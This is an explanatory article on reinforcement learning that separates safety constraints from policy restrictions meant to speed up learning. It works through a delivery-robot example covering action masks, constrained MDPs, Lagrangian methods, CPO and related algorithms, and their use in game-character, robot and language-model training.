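# Safety constraints and learning-speed restrictions in reinforcement learning

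## Two reasons to forbid an action

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make decisions by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. An agent that starts with no knowledge of its task has to try many actions, most of them bad, so designers often forbid some of them beforehand. They forbid some actions because they are dangerous, such as swinging a robot arm at full speed next to a person. They forbid other, harmless actions because trying them would waste training time.

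Researchers use the word "constraint" for two kinds of rule, which causes confusion. A *safety constraint* is a requirement on behaviour that must hold even if meeting it lowers the reward. A *policy restriction* limits the available actions only so that the agent learns faster, and the designer may drop it if it lowers the reward. The word "restriction" follows a proposal in *Constraint Sampling Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Theocharous and colleagues, 2021) to distinguish such rules from safety constraints.

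### States, actions and policies

The usual model of the agent's task is a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state s, which for a delivery robot might consist of its position, its battery charge and the address on the parcel. The agent picks an action a. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a, and returns a reward. A policy, written π, gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards, often with a discount that makes later rewards count for less, and the optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return. Because the designer specifies the reward, anything the designer cares about but leaves out of it has no effect on which policy is optimal.

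The agent does not know the rewards in advance, so it has to explore, which means sometimes taking actions that do not look best at the moment. A common method is to act at random on a small share of steps and follow the current best guess on the rest. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) identifies two problems with this method. Random exploration spends much of its time in irrelevant parts of the task, and it can lead the agent into states where it damages itself or something else. The survey adds that an agent without outside knowledge has to enter a harmful state before it can label it as harmful. So in a risky task, some of the knowledge about danger has to come from the designer.

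### One formula for both rules

The simplest way to supply such knowledge is an allowed-action set, C(s): a function that lists, for each state s, the actions the agent may take there. A policy obeys the rule if it never gives positive probability to an action outside the list. The policies that remain are

Π_C = { π : for every s and a, π(a|s) > 0 only if a ∈ C(s) }.

Mu and colleagues use this definition to speed up learning. *Guardian* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same definition, in different notation, for safety. It starts from a function g(s, a) that equals 1 if the action is permissible and 0 if it is not, collects the actions with g = 1 into a "safe action set", and allows only policies that choose actions from that set.

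The standard way to enforce such a list is an action mask, which gives forbidden actions zero probability before the agent chooses. The mask then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1 again (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022, *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*). This calculation is the same whatever the reason for forbidding an action. For example, if an agent has three equally likely actions and one is forbidden, it chooses each of the other two half the time.

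Even so, a small example shows how much the reason for forbidding an action matters. A delivery robot makes one choice and then stops. The shortcut across a busy courtyard gives a reward of 10 and carries a 5% chance of hitting someone. The long route gives a reward of 8 and wandering gives 0, both with no risk. The reward ignores collisions, so a robot that learned perfectly from it would take the shortcut every time and have about 50 collisions in 1,000 trips. A random trial counts as useful if it ends in a delivery.

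| Rule | Best possible reward | Chance that a random trial is useful | Chance of a collision in a random trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2/3 | 1.7% |
| Forbid wandering | 10 | 1 | 2.5% |
| Forbid the shortcut | 8 | 1/2 | 0 |

Forbidding wandering is a policy restriction. It leaves the best reward at 10 and raises the average reward of a random trial from 6 to 9. Such limits are *optimality-preserving*, meaning the agent can still find a policy as good as the best unrestricted one. Forbidding the shortcut is a safety constraint, and it intentionally lowers the best reward from 10 to 8. Each rule also partly works against the purpose of the other. Banning wandering removes a harmless way to waste a trial, so collisions become more likely during random training. Useful trials become rarer when the shortcut is banned, because only one of the two trips that deliver anything remains.

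Now suppose a second designer, who isn't thinking about pedestrians, wrongly believes the courtyard is a dead end and forbids the shortcut to save time. This designer writes C(s) = {long route, wander}, which is identical to the safety rule, and the best reward again falls to 8. The first designer gives up 2 points to avoid hitting people, but the second loses them by mistake, through a *misspecified restriction*, meaning one that excludes every best policy. The formula, the mask and the resulting reward are the same in both cases, so nobody could use them to tell the cases apart.

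The designer could replace the ban with a penalty p for each collision. The shortcut would then be worth 10 − 0.05p on average, so the long route would be better once p exceeds 40. But the designer has to pick p, and an agent that learns from the penalty has to hit people to discover it, about once in every 20 trips through the courtyard. Krasowski and colleagues add that a hand-written reward may omit important details, and that even a correct one does not guarantee a safe policy after training. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) raises a related objection about rules that have nothing to do with danger. In its setting, whether an action is permitted never changes and can be learned from a single attempt, but a penalty mixes that information with a noisy reward signal.

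C(s) cannot express every safety constraint, however, because it works one step at a time. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes safety rules that range from hard rules, which must hold at every step, through limits on the probability of a violation, to cost budgets, which cap the expected total cost over a run. A fixed list of permitted actions in each state cannot always express a cost budget.

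### Five questions for every rule

The formula shows little about why a rule exists, so identifying its purpose requires other information. Five questions identify that purpose, and their answers differ for the robot's two rules.

| Question | Forbid the shortcut | Forbid wandering |
|---|---|---|
| Why does the rule exist? | To prevent collisions | To save training trials |
| May it exclude the best policy? | Yes, and here it does | No, or it costs reward for nothing |
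| Does it hold in training, in use or both? | Both, if the robot trains among people | Training only; a robot that has learned does not wander |
| What follows if it is wrong or someone removes it? | A wrong rule gives up reward or lets collisions through; removing it brings back the 5% risk | A wrong rule hides the best action; removing it makes learning slower |
| What evidence supports it? | Facts about pedestrians in the courtyard | A comparison of learning with and without the rule |

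The reason for forbidding an action matters most when the designer is unsure about the action. In the systems that Krasowski and colleagues survey, a function checks each action against a model of the environment and passes only those it can verify as safe. It may reject a harmless action, but it never passes a dangerous one, provided the model covers everything relevant that can happen. A designer who wants only speed should keep an action when in doubt, because a useless action wastes some trials, while removing the best action reduces reward for as long as the rule stands.

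Even safety researchers differ on whether constraints must hold during training, use, or both. García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as covering constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes", which includes methods that apply them in only one phase. Krasowski and colleagues reserve "provably safe" for methods with hard guarantees in both phases. When safety is built into the learning objective, an agent can behave dangerously early in training. It usually settles on a safer policy later, but with no formal guarantee. That may be acceptable in a simulator, where a collision hurts nobody.

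Rules can also become outdated. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* criticises the common assumption that a safety constraint stays valid after deployment. Conditions change, and the original specification may have been incomplete. If a school gate opens on the long route, the robot's safety rule needs another entry, however good the original data were. An outdated policy restriction is a milder problem, at least where the reward covers everything that matters, because the designer can see the lost reward and drop the restriction.

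A learning curve can be evidence for a policy restriction, but it is almost no evidence for a safety constraint, which needs a model of what the actions do or data about harm. Either can take substantial resources to obtain, as can knowledge of which actions are permissible at all. Reboul and colleagues point out that standard theory treats the permitted actions as known before learning begins, but in civil engineering, where each action refines a building design, checking whether a single refinement is permitted may take extensive simulation.

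### How the purposes became mixed

Researchers have mixed the two reasons since the field began. Krasowski and colleagues trace the discussion of risk in reinforcement learning to at least the 1990s, and report that researchers combined safety with learning to focus the agent on "relevant or safe regions" and to make it converge faster.

An experiment from the early 1990s shows why the combination was attractive. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Motion Planning*, Singh, Barto and colleagues simulated a mobile robot that had to reach a goal quickly without touching the walls. The agent learned only in what proportion to blend two ready-made controllers at each point, rather than choosing accelerations freely. One controller steered directly away from obstacles and the other steered parallel to them. For an idealised robot with no limit on its acceleration, every blend reaches the goal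 without a collision. The simulated robot had such a limit, so the guarantee did not strictly hold, though the risk of collision was lower.

In an environment of two rooms joined by a corridor, Singh and colleagues compared this robot with one that chose raw accelerations. The less restricted robot needed more than 20,000 trials to reach the level that the restricted one reached in 100, and it crashed into the walls more than 200 times, but its final solution was 6% better. Restricting the actions had thus made learning both safer and faster. Whether to accept the 6% loss depends on the purpose of the restriction. If it is there for speed, it makes sense to lift it once the robot drives well, so that the robot can improve further, but a restriction meant to keep the robot off the walls should stay. Singh and colleagues claimed both benefits and considered the loss a fair trade for safety,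 though they also warned designers to make sure that the action set still allows a policy close to the best one.

Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, put safety first much more clearly. Their agent picks from a "set of allowed actions" A(s), the same object as C(s), designed using a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to each state. In the simplest version, every allowed action either brings the system into a target region or lowers the number by at least a fixed amount. If the number starts at 12 and each step lowers it by at least 3, the system reaches the target within four steps, even if the agent chooses among the allowed actions at random. This is the sort of evidence a safety constraint needs, because it does not depend on how well the agent has learned. Perkins and Barto concede that restricting the actions may rule out better behaviour.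 They also report faster learning in their simulations, as a practical benefit in addition to the guarantee.

Later work often joined the two aims in a single phrase. García and Fernández (2012), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, present "safe and efficient exploration" as one challenge. Their 2015 survey includes methods that were not designed for safety. The winning entry in a 2009 helicopter-control competition, for instance, started from copies of error-free teacher policies, which made it converge quickly and, indirectly, crash less. García and Fernández acknowledge that such methods had other origins, but readers can easily miss this when the methods appear under "safe reinforcement learning".

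The term "mask" also covers restrictions made for different reasons. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) describes masks as excluding actions that are "irrelevant, unavailable or unsafe", which combines a time-saving rule, a fact about the environment and a safety rule. Actions that are available in this sense are called *valid actions*, those that the rules or physics of the environment allow in the current state. Krasowski and colleagues list a mask that blocks illegal moves in a game among provably safe methods, although such moves endanger no one.

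Mohan, Zhang and Lindauer (2023) separate the two reasons most clearly in *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of ways to build prior knowledge into learning. They acknowledge that safe exploration overlaps with other forms of directed exploration, since both use outside knowledge to steer what the agent tries. But they distinguish safe exploration by its goal of safety, which may reduce sample efficiency (how well the agent performs for a given amount of experience).

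The evidence suggests that a restriction's effect on learning speed doesn't reveal its goal, because safety constraints can either speed learning up or slow it down. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) credits masking with both faster learning and enforced safety. It cites a driving system whose mask avoided all collisions on a set of recorded highway traffic while learning substantially faster than unsafe exploration. In *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that safety constraints often slow learning and can lower final performance. They studied a safety layer that alters a robot's actions near a constraint boundary. The layer weakened movements away from the boundary as well as towards it, which made it hard for the robot to get back to safer ground.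 When they changed the layer to act only on movements towards the boundary, the robot learned significantly faster, and the safety guarantee stayed the same as long as the model and the constraints were exact.

A designer can keep the two purposes separate within one system. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) describes a flight controller with a shield, a component that blocks actions that would break a safety specification. The actions that remain form the admissible set, and a smaller set within it contains only those close to the previous command, to keep the controls from changing abruptly. The agent chooses from the smaller set when it can, but uses the whole admissible set to update its estimates of each action's value. The estimates therefore still include a better manoeuvre that the preference for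 smooth control excludes at some step, but never an action that the shield blocks.

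## Constrained reinforcement learning with a safety budget

For cost budgets, such as "at most one collision in a hundred trips on average", researchers use the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It adds two things to the ordinary model: a cost, which counts harm separately from reward, and a budget d, the highest expected cost the designer accepts. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, write the problem as

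maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J(π) is the expected return of policy π and J_C(π) is its expected total cost, discounted in the same way. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit.

The appeal of a safety budget is mostly practical, because the designer only has to decide how many collisions are tolerable, instead of picking a penalty for each one. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, point out that too large a penalty can stop the agent exploring enough, while too small a penalty can lead to hazardous behaviour. The mathematics doesn't require the cost to be a harm, though, so a designer can budget fuel in the same way.

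Let q be the share of trips on which the delivery robot takes the shortcut. It takes the long route on the rest, since wandering earns nothing and is no safer. The expected reward per trip is then 8 + 2q, and the expected number of collisions per trip is 0.05q. With a budget of 0.01 expected collisions per trip, q can be at most 0.2, so the robot takes the shortcut 20% of the time and earns an average of 8.4 per trip. It has about 10 collisions in 1,000 trips, compared with 50 if it always took the shortcut. A budget of zero bans the shortcut and reduces the reward to 8. A budget of 0.05 or more has no effect, because the robot can always take the shortcut without exceeding it.

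With the 0.01 budget, the best policy has to choose randomly between the shortcut and the long route. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that picks one fixed action in each state, but here the best policy of that kind takes the long route, which has a value of 8. An allowed-action set can't make the robot take the shortcut 20% of the time either, because it can only permit the shortcut every time or forbid it.

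### Putting a price on collisions

The standard way to solve a CMDP is to turn the budget into a price. The Lagrangian subtracts from the reward a charge λ, never negative, for each unit of cost above the budget:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d).

Suppose one player chooses the policy to maximize L, and an opponent then chooses λ to minimize it. If the policy is over budget, the bracket is positive and the opponent can make L arbitrarily low by raising λ. If the policy is within budget, λ = 0 minimizes L, leaving only the reward. The first player therefore does best by choosing the highest-reward policy that meets the budget, which solves the original problem.

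For the robot, L = 8 + 0.01λ + (2 − 0.05λ)q. If the opponent sets λ first, the robot's best reply is q = 1 when λ is below 40, giving L = 10 − 0.04λ, and q = 0 when λ is above 40, giving L = 8 + 0.01λ. The opponent therefore minimizes L by setting λ = 40, where L = 8.4, the same value as before. At this budget, the exchange rate between reward and safety is 40 points per expected collision, because the shortcut gains 2 points for 0.05 expected collisions. Raising the budget from 0.01 to 0.02 would add 0.4 points.

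As with the earlier collision penalty, the two routes tie at a penalty of 40, so no fixed penalty makes the robot settle on a 20% share. Its behaviour jumps from always taking the shortcut to never taking it. Achiam and colleagues found a similar jump with a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe zone. The robot violated the safety constraint heavily with a penalty coefficient of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a coefficient of 5.

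Lagrangian methods avoid the guesswork by adjusting λ during training. After each batch of experience the algorithm estimates the cost of the current policy and sets

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C(π) − d)),

where η is a step size. The price goes up while the policy is over budget and comes down while it is under.

### Why training breaks the limit

This rule can react only after the policy has exceeded the safety budget. Suppose the robot starts with λ = 0 and η = 75, and learns the best policy for each value of λ before λ changes. Each round on the shortcut exceeds the budget by 0.04 and raises λ by 3, so the robot takes the shortcut for 14 rounds before λ passes 40. It then switches to the long route, which is 0.01 under budget and lowers λ by 0.75 per round. After three rounds, λ is 39.75 and the robot returns to the shortcut. From then on, it alternates one round on the shortcut with four on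 the long route.

The average over the cycle is 20%, as the budget requires, but no single round uses the 20% policy, and every fifth round has five times the permitted collision rate. Collisions are even more frequent at the start. If a round is 100 trips, the robot has about 70 collisions in the first 14 rounds, while the budget allows 14.

Practical algorithms change the policy gradually, but they have the same delay. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, describe it as a well-known weakness that makes agents behave unsafely while λ is still small and too cautiously once it has grown large. Achiam and colleagues note that this kind of update guarantees only that the policy meets the limit at convergence. In their experiments, the ant trained this way roughly kept to its limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and its cost rose too quickly for λ to adjust in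 time. They also tried starting λ at 1,000 with a simpler simulated robot, which kept the robot within the limit but could substantially reduce its reward.

As with a penalty, the algorithm has to count real collisions to estimate the cost, unless it trains in a simulator or offline on recorded data.

### What an average permits

Even a perfectly trained policy can commit individual violations while staying within a budget on expected cost. The robot's 10 collisions in 1,000 trips, for example, don't break its rule. The average also doesn't show how harm is spread across runs. A policy with an average cost of 25 per run might have a cost of 100 in a quarter of the runs and zero in the rest. Discounting also gives later harm less weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision at step 100 counts about 0.37 times as much as one at the start.

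Other ways of writing a safety constraint are stricter. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven formulations. The table applies each to the robot, with a cost of 1 per collision and a limit of 0.01.

| What must stay within the limit | Highest share of shortcuts |
|---|---|
| Expected total cost | 20% |
| Expected number of visits to unsafe states | 20% |
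| Probability of ever entering an unsafe state | 20% |
| Expected cost at each step | 20% |
| Total cost, with probability 1 | 0 |
| Cost at every step, with probability 1 and a fixed limit | 0 |
| Cost at every step, with probability 1 and a limit that can change | 0 |

The robot makes only one decision per trip, so the seven rules give just two answers. Over longer runs they differ further, and some imply others:

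- A cap on expected visits to unsafe states is a special case of a cap on expected total cost, with a cost of 1 for each step in an unsafe state.
- Without discounting, a cap on expected visits also caps the probability of any visit, because that probability can't exceed the expected number. The reverse fails. If one run in 100 enters an unsafe state and stays for 50 steps, the probability is 0.01 but the expected number of visits is 0.5.
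- A total cost that stays within the limit with probability 1 must also do so on average. The reverse fails, as the robot's 20% policy shows.
- A fixed limit at every step is a special case of a limit that can change.

Wachi and colleagues also show how to turn a limit on the total cost into limits at each step by tracking the remaining budget. If the total budget is 3 and the agent has spent 1, it may spend at most 2 on the next step. This works for limits on expected cost and for limits that hold with probability 1. The step limits must depend on earlier spending. If the agent may spend a total budget of 1 on either of two steps, limits fixed in advance would have to be 1 at each step, which would let it spend 2 in total.

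Wachi and colleagues observe that rules which must hold with probability 1 usually achieve more safety but less reward. Among the methods they list for expected total cost that learn by interacting with the environment, only DOPE guarantees safety during training. Most of the methods they list for limits that must hold at every step with probability 1 also guarantee it, and safety shields have the same goal.

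### When the constraint disappears

A designer who knows exactly which actions are feasible can sometimes remove the constraint from the learning problem. *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this for rules that limit the cost of every single transition. The method starts from a feasibility model, which accepts an action only if it breaks no limit now and leaves some way to avoid breaking one later, whatever state comes next. The second condition matters for anything that cannot stop at once, such as a car at full speed one metre from a wall, which has hit nothing yet but can no longer avoid the crash.

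Theile and colleagues then train a generator that turns a state and a code z into an action. If the generator is perfect, every code produces a feasible action and every feasible action has a code. A separate policy learns which code earns the most reward. With a perfect generator, this policy faces an ordinary Markov decision process because none of its choices can break a limit. A generator that produced infeasible actions would allow violations, and one that left out some feasible actions might exclude the best one, as a misspecified restriction can.

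The result does not extend to budgets on expected cost. Under a budget of 0.01, the robot can take the shortcut on 20% of trips, so the shortcut cannot be classified as either feasible or infeasible. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) summarises the finding more loosely, saying that a perfect feasibility model reduces a CMDP to an unconstrained problem. That holds when the limit applies to every transition, but not for CMDPs in the usual sense, which limit expected cost.

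Theile and colleagues state that action mapping is meant to make learning faster and better, not to guarantee compliance, even though the limits in their experiments concern collisions, joint speeds and the like. They tested the method on a simulated seven-joint robot arm that had to reach a target among obstacles. The simulation ignored inertia, so the arm could always stop, and checking one step ahead gave a perfect feasibility model. Action mapping learned much faster than the standard algorithm PPO and reached a higher final reward than both PPO and a Lagrangian version of it. The learned generator still produced some infeasible movements. When the researchers replaced these with standing still, the violations disappeared and performance improved further.

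The other test involved an aircraft-like agent that had to keep a constant speed and could not turn sharply. It had no safe way to stand still, and the feasibility model was only approximate because it checked 64 points along each planned curve. Action mapping again did best, but it still committed some violations. The Lagrangian method violated the limits slightly less often than the unconstrained baseline but failed to learn the task. Each method had only three training runs, so these results are better evidence for large differences than for small ones.

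### Two constraints in one update

Constrained Policy Optimization, or CPO, the method that Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, was an attempt to keep the policy close to its cost limit throughout training. It is also a good example of how little the word "constraint" reveals, because each update has two of them and only one concerns safety. Starting from the current policy π_k, CPO looks for a new policy π that solves

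maximise E[A(s, a)] subject to

J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d,

D(π, π_k) ≤ δ.

Here γ is the discount factor. The advantage A(s, a) measures how much more reward an action brings than the current policy's average behaviour in that state, and A_C does the same for cost. The averages are over states the current policy visits and actions the new policy would choose. D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the action probabilities have changed.

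The line with d is a safety constraint if the cost measures harm. It requires the current policy's cost plus the predicted change to stay within budget. The line with δ limits how far the policy can move in one update. Researchers call the policies within that distance the trust region. This limit is meant to keep learning stable, since a neural network policy can collapse after one bad update. The algorithm predicts the effect of a change from data that the old policy collected, and these predictions get worse as the new policy moves away from the old one.

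The step limit does not measure harm. If the robot takes the shortcut on 20% of trips, with δ = 0.01 and no cost limit, one update can raise that share to almost 26%. About a dozen updates can raise it past 90% without any of them exceeding the step limit. A robot that already takes the shortcut on every trip and continues to do so also stays within the limit, because its policy does not change.

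Experiments with an older method, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), show the same thing. TRPO has the step limit but no cost limit. Achiam and colleagues call it "unconstrained" and included it to check that the behaviour with the highest reward would break the cost limits, which it did. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, also lists TRPO under "Unconstrained RL", and in the same entry writes its update as a maximisation subject to the step limit. Zhang and colleagues name the two conditions in CPO more clearly, as the "cost constraint" and the "trust region constraint". The step limit isn't quite a policy restriction either, because the region moves with the policy and so rules out no action permanently.

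It does support safety indirectly, because CPO's cost prediction is only reliable near the current policy. Achiam and colleagues prove that after an update that satisfies both conditions, the true cost is at most

d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. Cutting δ to a quarter halves the possible overshoot, if ε stays the same. The guarantee is weak in practice, though. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the extra term is about 1,400 times ε. And without the cost constraint there would be no d in the formula to stay close to.

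The two limits can also conflict. After a bad update, the policy may be so far over budget that no policy within the step limit meets the cost limit. CPO then keeps the step limit, because its predictions become unreliable for larger steps, and uses the whole step to reduce the cost. A robot that takes shortcuts 90% of the time would need about a dozen updates to return to 20%, and until then it would exceed the budget meant to protect people.

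In the 2017 experiments, CPO stayed close to the limit in all the simulated tasks, while the Lagrangian method often overshot or overcorrected. CPO recomputes its multipliers at each update, so they don't have to climb slowly from zero. In most tasks, Achiam and colleagues also gave CPO a safety margin by adding to the cost a learned estimate of the probability of soon entering an unsafe state. However, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024) report in *Embedding Safety into RL* that CPO tends to oscillate around the limit with high overshoot, because its cost estimates are noisy and the limit has no influence until the policy is close to it. Wachi and colleagues list no safety guarantee for CPO during or after training.

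### Attempts to shorten the violations

Milosevic and colleagues' method, C-TRPO, changes how the step limit measures the distance between policies by adding a term that grows without bound as the new policy approaches the cost budget. Every policy within the step limit, or trust region, is then also within budget, but only because the designers included the cost in the distance. If the algorithm could calculate this distance exactly and started from a safe policy, it would never exceed the budget. In practice it has to estimate the costs and sometimes leaves the safe region. It then only reduces cost until the policy is back under 80% of the budget.

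Milosevic and colleagues measured safety during training by adding up the excess over the budget at every update. On average across eight simulated tasks, C-TRPO finished within budget and had a notably smaller total excess than the other high-reward methods. A Lagrangian version of TRPO also finished within budget, but its total excess was much larger, a difference that the final costs alone don't show.

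Work from 2026 has focused on the delay in λ. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats training as a feedback loop that controls cost, and uses a controller that estimates and compensates for disturbances. The ordinary λ update is a special case of this. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the single λ with a neural network that gives each state its own multiplier, so the penalty can be high in the courtyard and low elsewhere. The network makes the oscillation worse, so the method adds a correction that reacts immediately.

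Belouadah and colleagues add a similar correction to a single multiplier. Whenever the policy is over budget, their method, CSPO, uses

λ + α w (J_C(π) − d)

in place of λ. The extra charge appears as soon as the policy overspends and vanishes once it is back within budget. The weight w is small where a slight change in the policy has a large effect on cost, which prevents overcorrection, and α sets how aggressive the recovery is.

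They compared CSPO with eleven other methods on nine simulated tasks, each with a cost limit of 25. CSPO finished below the limit on all nine, though not always with the highest reward. On the running task HalfCheetah, it earned about 2,008, while Zhang and colleagues' method earned about 2,871 and also stayed within the limit. On CarButton, a navigation task, CPO finished with a cost of 33.3 and C-TRPO with 34.8. C-TRPO exceeded the limit on three of the nine tasks despite its good average in the earlier comparison, so an average over tasks can hide violations, just as an average over runs can.

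CSPO also recovered quickly from violations and had few of them, but Belouadah and colleagues excluded the first 30% of training when they measured how often violations occurred. This is a reasonable way to compare how well algorithms settle into safe behavior, but for a robot that trains among people, it leaves out the period when an inexperienced agent is likely to do much of its damage.

Benchmark designers also tend to choose these budgets for convenience rather than from evidence about harm. In their speed-limit tasks, Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at half the speed that an unconstrained agent reached after a million samples. That limit is strict enough to show differences between the algorithms, which is enough for a benchmark. To set a limit for a robot crossing a real courtyard, a designer has to find out how fast it can go before it injures someone.

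## The same budgets used to specify behaviour

The cost in a CMDP need not be a harm, so a method that uses a CMDP is not automatically safe reinforcement learning. The two are easy to confuse because they often appear together. Belouadah and colleagues describe CMDPs as the typical model for safe reinforcement learning, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers them in its chapter on safety. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Roy, Girgis and colleagues noted that researchers had used constrained methods almost exclusively for safety. They applied these methods to the design of video-game characters instead.

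### Rules for a video-game character

In the first test, a character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker at least 90% of the time. It also had to stay out of lava and avoid running out of energy, each 99% of the time. Designers usually handle such rules with penalties and have to choose a separate weight for each one.

Roy and colleagues tried seven weights per rule, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, in every combination. With only the marker rule, every weight produced a character that obeyed it, and many of these characters also navigated well. When they added the lava rule, only 2 of the 49 combinations gave a character that obeyed both rules and did well at the task. With all three rules, none of the 343 combinations did.

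Their alternative lets the designer state directly how often each behaviour may occur. Each cost is an indicator: C_k(s, a) equals 1 if the character shows behaviour k at that step and 0 if it does not. Dividing the expected total cost by Z = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^T, the sum of the discount weights over an episode, gives the (discounted) share of time the character spends on that behaviour:

share of time on behaviour k = J_C_k(π) / Z.

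With a discount factor of 0.9 and a long episode, Z is about 10, so "at most 1% of the time in lava" becomes a cost budget of 0.1. In practice, the algorithm skips the discounting and measures the share of recent steps in which the behaviour occurs. To require a behaviour, the designer limits its absence, for example by allowing the character to look away from the marker at most 10% of the time. The designer can choose a sensible limit without first training an unconstrained agent.

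The algorithm still has to balance the rules against each other. If the character takes a long time to learn a rule, an ordinary Lagrange multiplier can become large enough to destabilise learning. Roy and colleagues therefore make all the weights add up to 1:

λ_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(a₀) + Σ_j exp(z_j)).

Here z_k rises while the character breaks rule k, a₀ is a constant, and the reward gets the remaining weight, λ₀. To test this, they gave the character an impossible rule, never to touch the ground, and replaced it with a feasible one after 7.5 million steps. Learning collapsed with ordinary multipliers but stayed stable with the normalised ones.

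Normalising creates a new problem, because several broken rules together can leave almost no weight for the reward. With five rules (the original three, a speed limit and a limit on time off the ground), the character learned to obey them all but never learned to reach the goal. Roy and colleagues then added a success constraint, which requires the character to reach the goal in at least 99% of episodes. They also set the reward's weight to the larger of λ₀ and the success constraint's weight. If each of the six constraints has a weight of 0.16, for example, λ₀ is only 0.04, and this change raises the reward's weight to 0.16.

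With both additions, the character obeyed all five rules and solved the task. The constrained runs aren't exactly comparable with the hand-tuned penalty runs, since they lasted 10 million steps rather than 3 million. But the search over 343 penalty combinations used about a billion steps in total, and none of them was usable. The method also worked with four rules in a much larger world with multi-storey buildings, tunnels and jump pads, where training took up to 50 million steps.

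If this character looks away from the marker too often, the result is a design fault. Even the lava rule protects nobody, although a similar rule could keep a real robot out of a dangerous area. Roy and colleagues explain that the success constraint encourages the character to go through policies that break the rules before it reaches better ones. Breaking rules during training is harmless in a game, but not when a robot trains among people.

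### A robot task built only from constraints

*Constraints as Rewards* (Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues, 2025) went further and set the reward to zero. The Lagrangian then contains only the constraints, and the multipliers set their relative weights during training. All policies that meet every constraint are equally good, so the method suits tasks with a clear finished state. Ishihara and colleagues acknowledge that it may not suit open-ended goals such as walking as fast as possible.

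Their task was to make Tachyon 3, a robot with six telescopic legs, stand up from an arbitrary pose. They used five kinds of constraint:

- At the end, each hip angle must be within 0.001 radians of its target and each knee position within 0.001 metres.
- At the end, the body must be parallel to the floor.
- The robot must not fall over.
- The body must not touch the floor.
- No hip joint may turn faster than 2 radians per second.

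As the multipliers change, so do the values the agent has to learn. Ishihara and colleagues therefore used QRSAC-Lagrangian, an algorithm that estimates the whole distribution of future outcomes instead of only the average. A Lagrangian version of the standard algorithm SAC reached similar final performance but learned more slowly, while a Lagrangian version of PPO failed to learn the task.

Ishihara and colleagues also compared their method with five hand-designed reward functions, using only the pose and falling constraints to keep the comparison fair. The constraints got the robot into the upright pose, but none of the reward functions did. They do not claim that no reward function could work. They then trained a policy with all five kinds of constraint and ran it on the real robot without further training. The robot stood up from all 19 poses they tried, including 9 difficult ones with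 extended knees.

Adding the constraints in stages showed how they interact. With only the pose and falling constraints, the highest joint speed averaged 3.0 radians per second over ten simulated runs. Adding a constraint against the body touching the floor raised it to 8.9, and then adding the speed limit lowered it to 1.1. With all five constraints, it was 1.7, and the final tilt was below 0.1 degrees. The body still touched the floor 0.6% of the time, although the constraint allowed no contact.

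The consequences of violating these constraints differ. A robot that ends up slightly tilted has done its job badly, but one that swings a leg too fast may damage itself or hit someone. Ishihara and colleagues set the speed limit to prevent dangerous swings, so it is a safety constraint, even though the algorithm handles it the same way as the constraint on the final pose.

### Constraints in language-model training

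Designers can specify a language model's behaviour in the same way. Suppose a model solves school maths problems and earns more reward for shorter answers, but 99% of its answers must follow a given format. An answer that breaks the format is a nuisance for the reader, but if a driving model had to complete 99% of its trips without a collision, a violation could kill someone.

A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), complicates the use of multipliers. It samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If the designer first combines reward and cost into a single score, R − λC, GRPO divides both terms by the same standard deviation, which depends on λ.

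Suppose the reward has a standard deviation of 0.1 within the group, half the answers break the format rule, and breaking the rule is unrelated to the reward. The cost then has a standard deviation of 0.5. The table shows each term's standard deviation after the division, which measures how strongly the term affects the final scores.

| Multiplier λ | Influence of the reward | Influence of the format rule |
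|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.98 |

Raising λ tenfold only about doubles the influence of the rule, but it also cuts the influence of the reward by more than three quarters. With several rules, raising one multiplier would also weaken all the others. The designer can avoid this by standardising the reward and each cost separately before combining them, so that changing a rule's λ affects only that rule. But λ is then no longer a fixed penalty per violation, because the standard deviations vary from group to group.

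### Sorting rules by what a violation means

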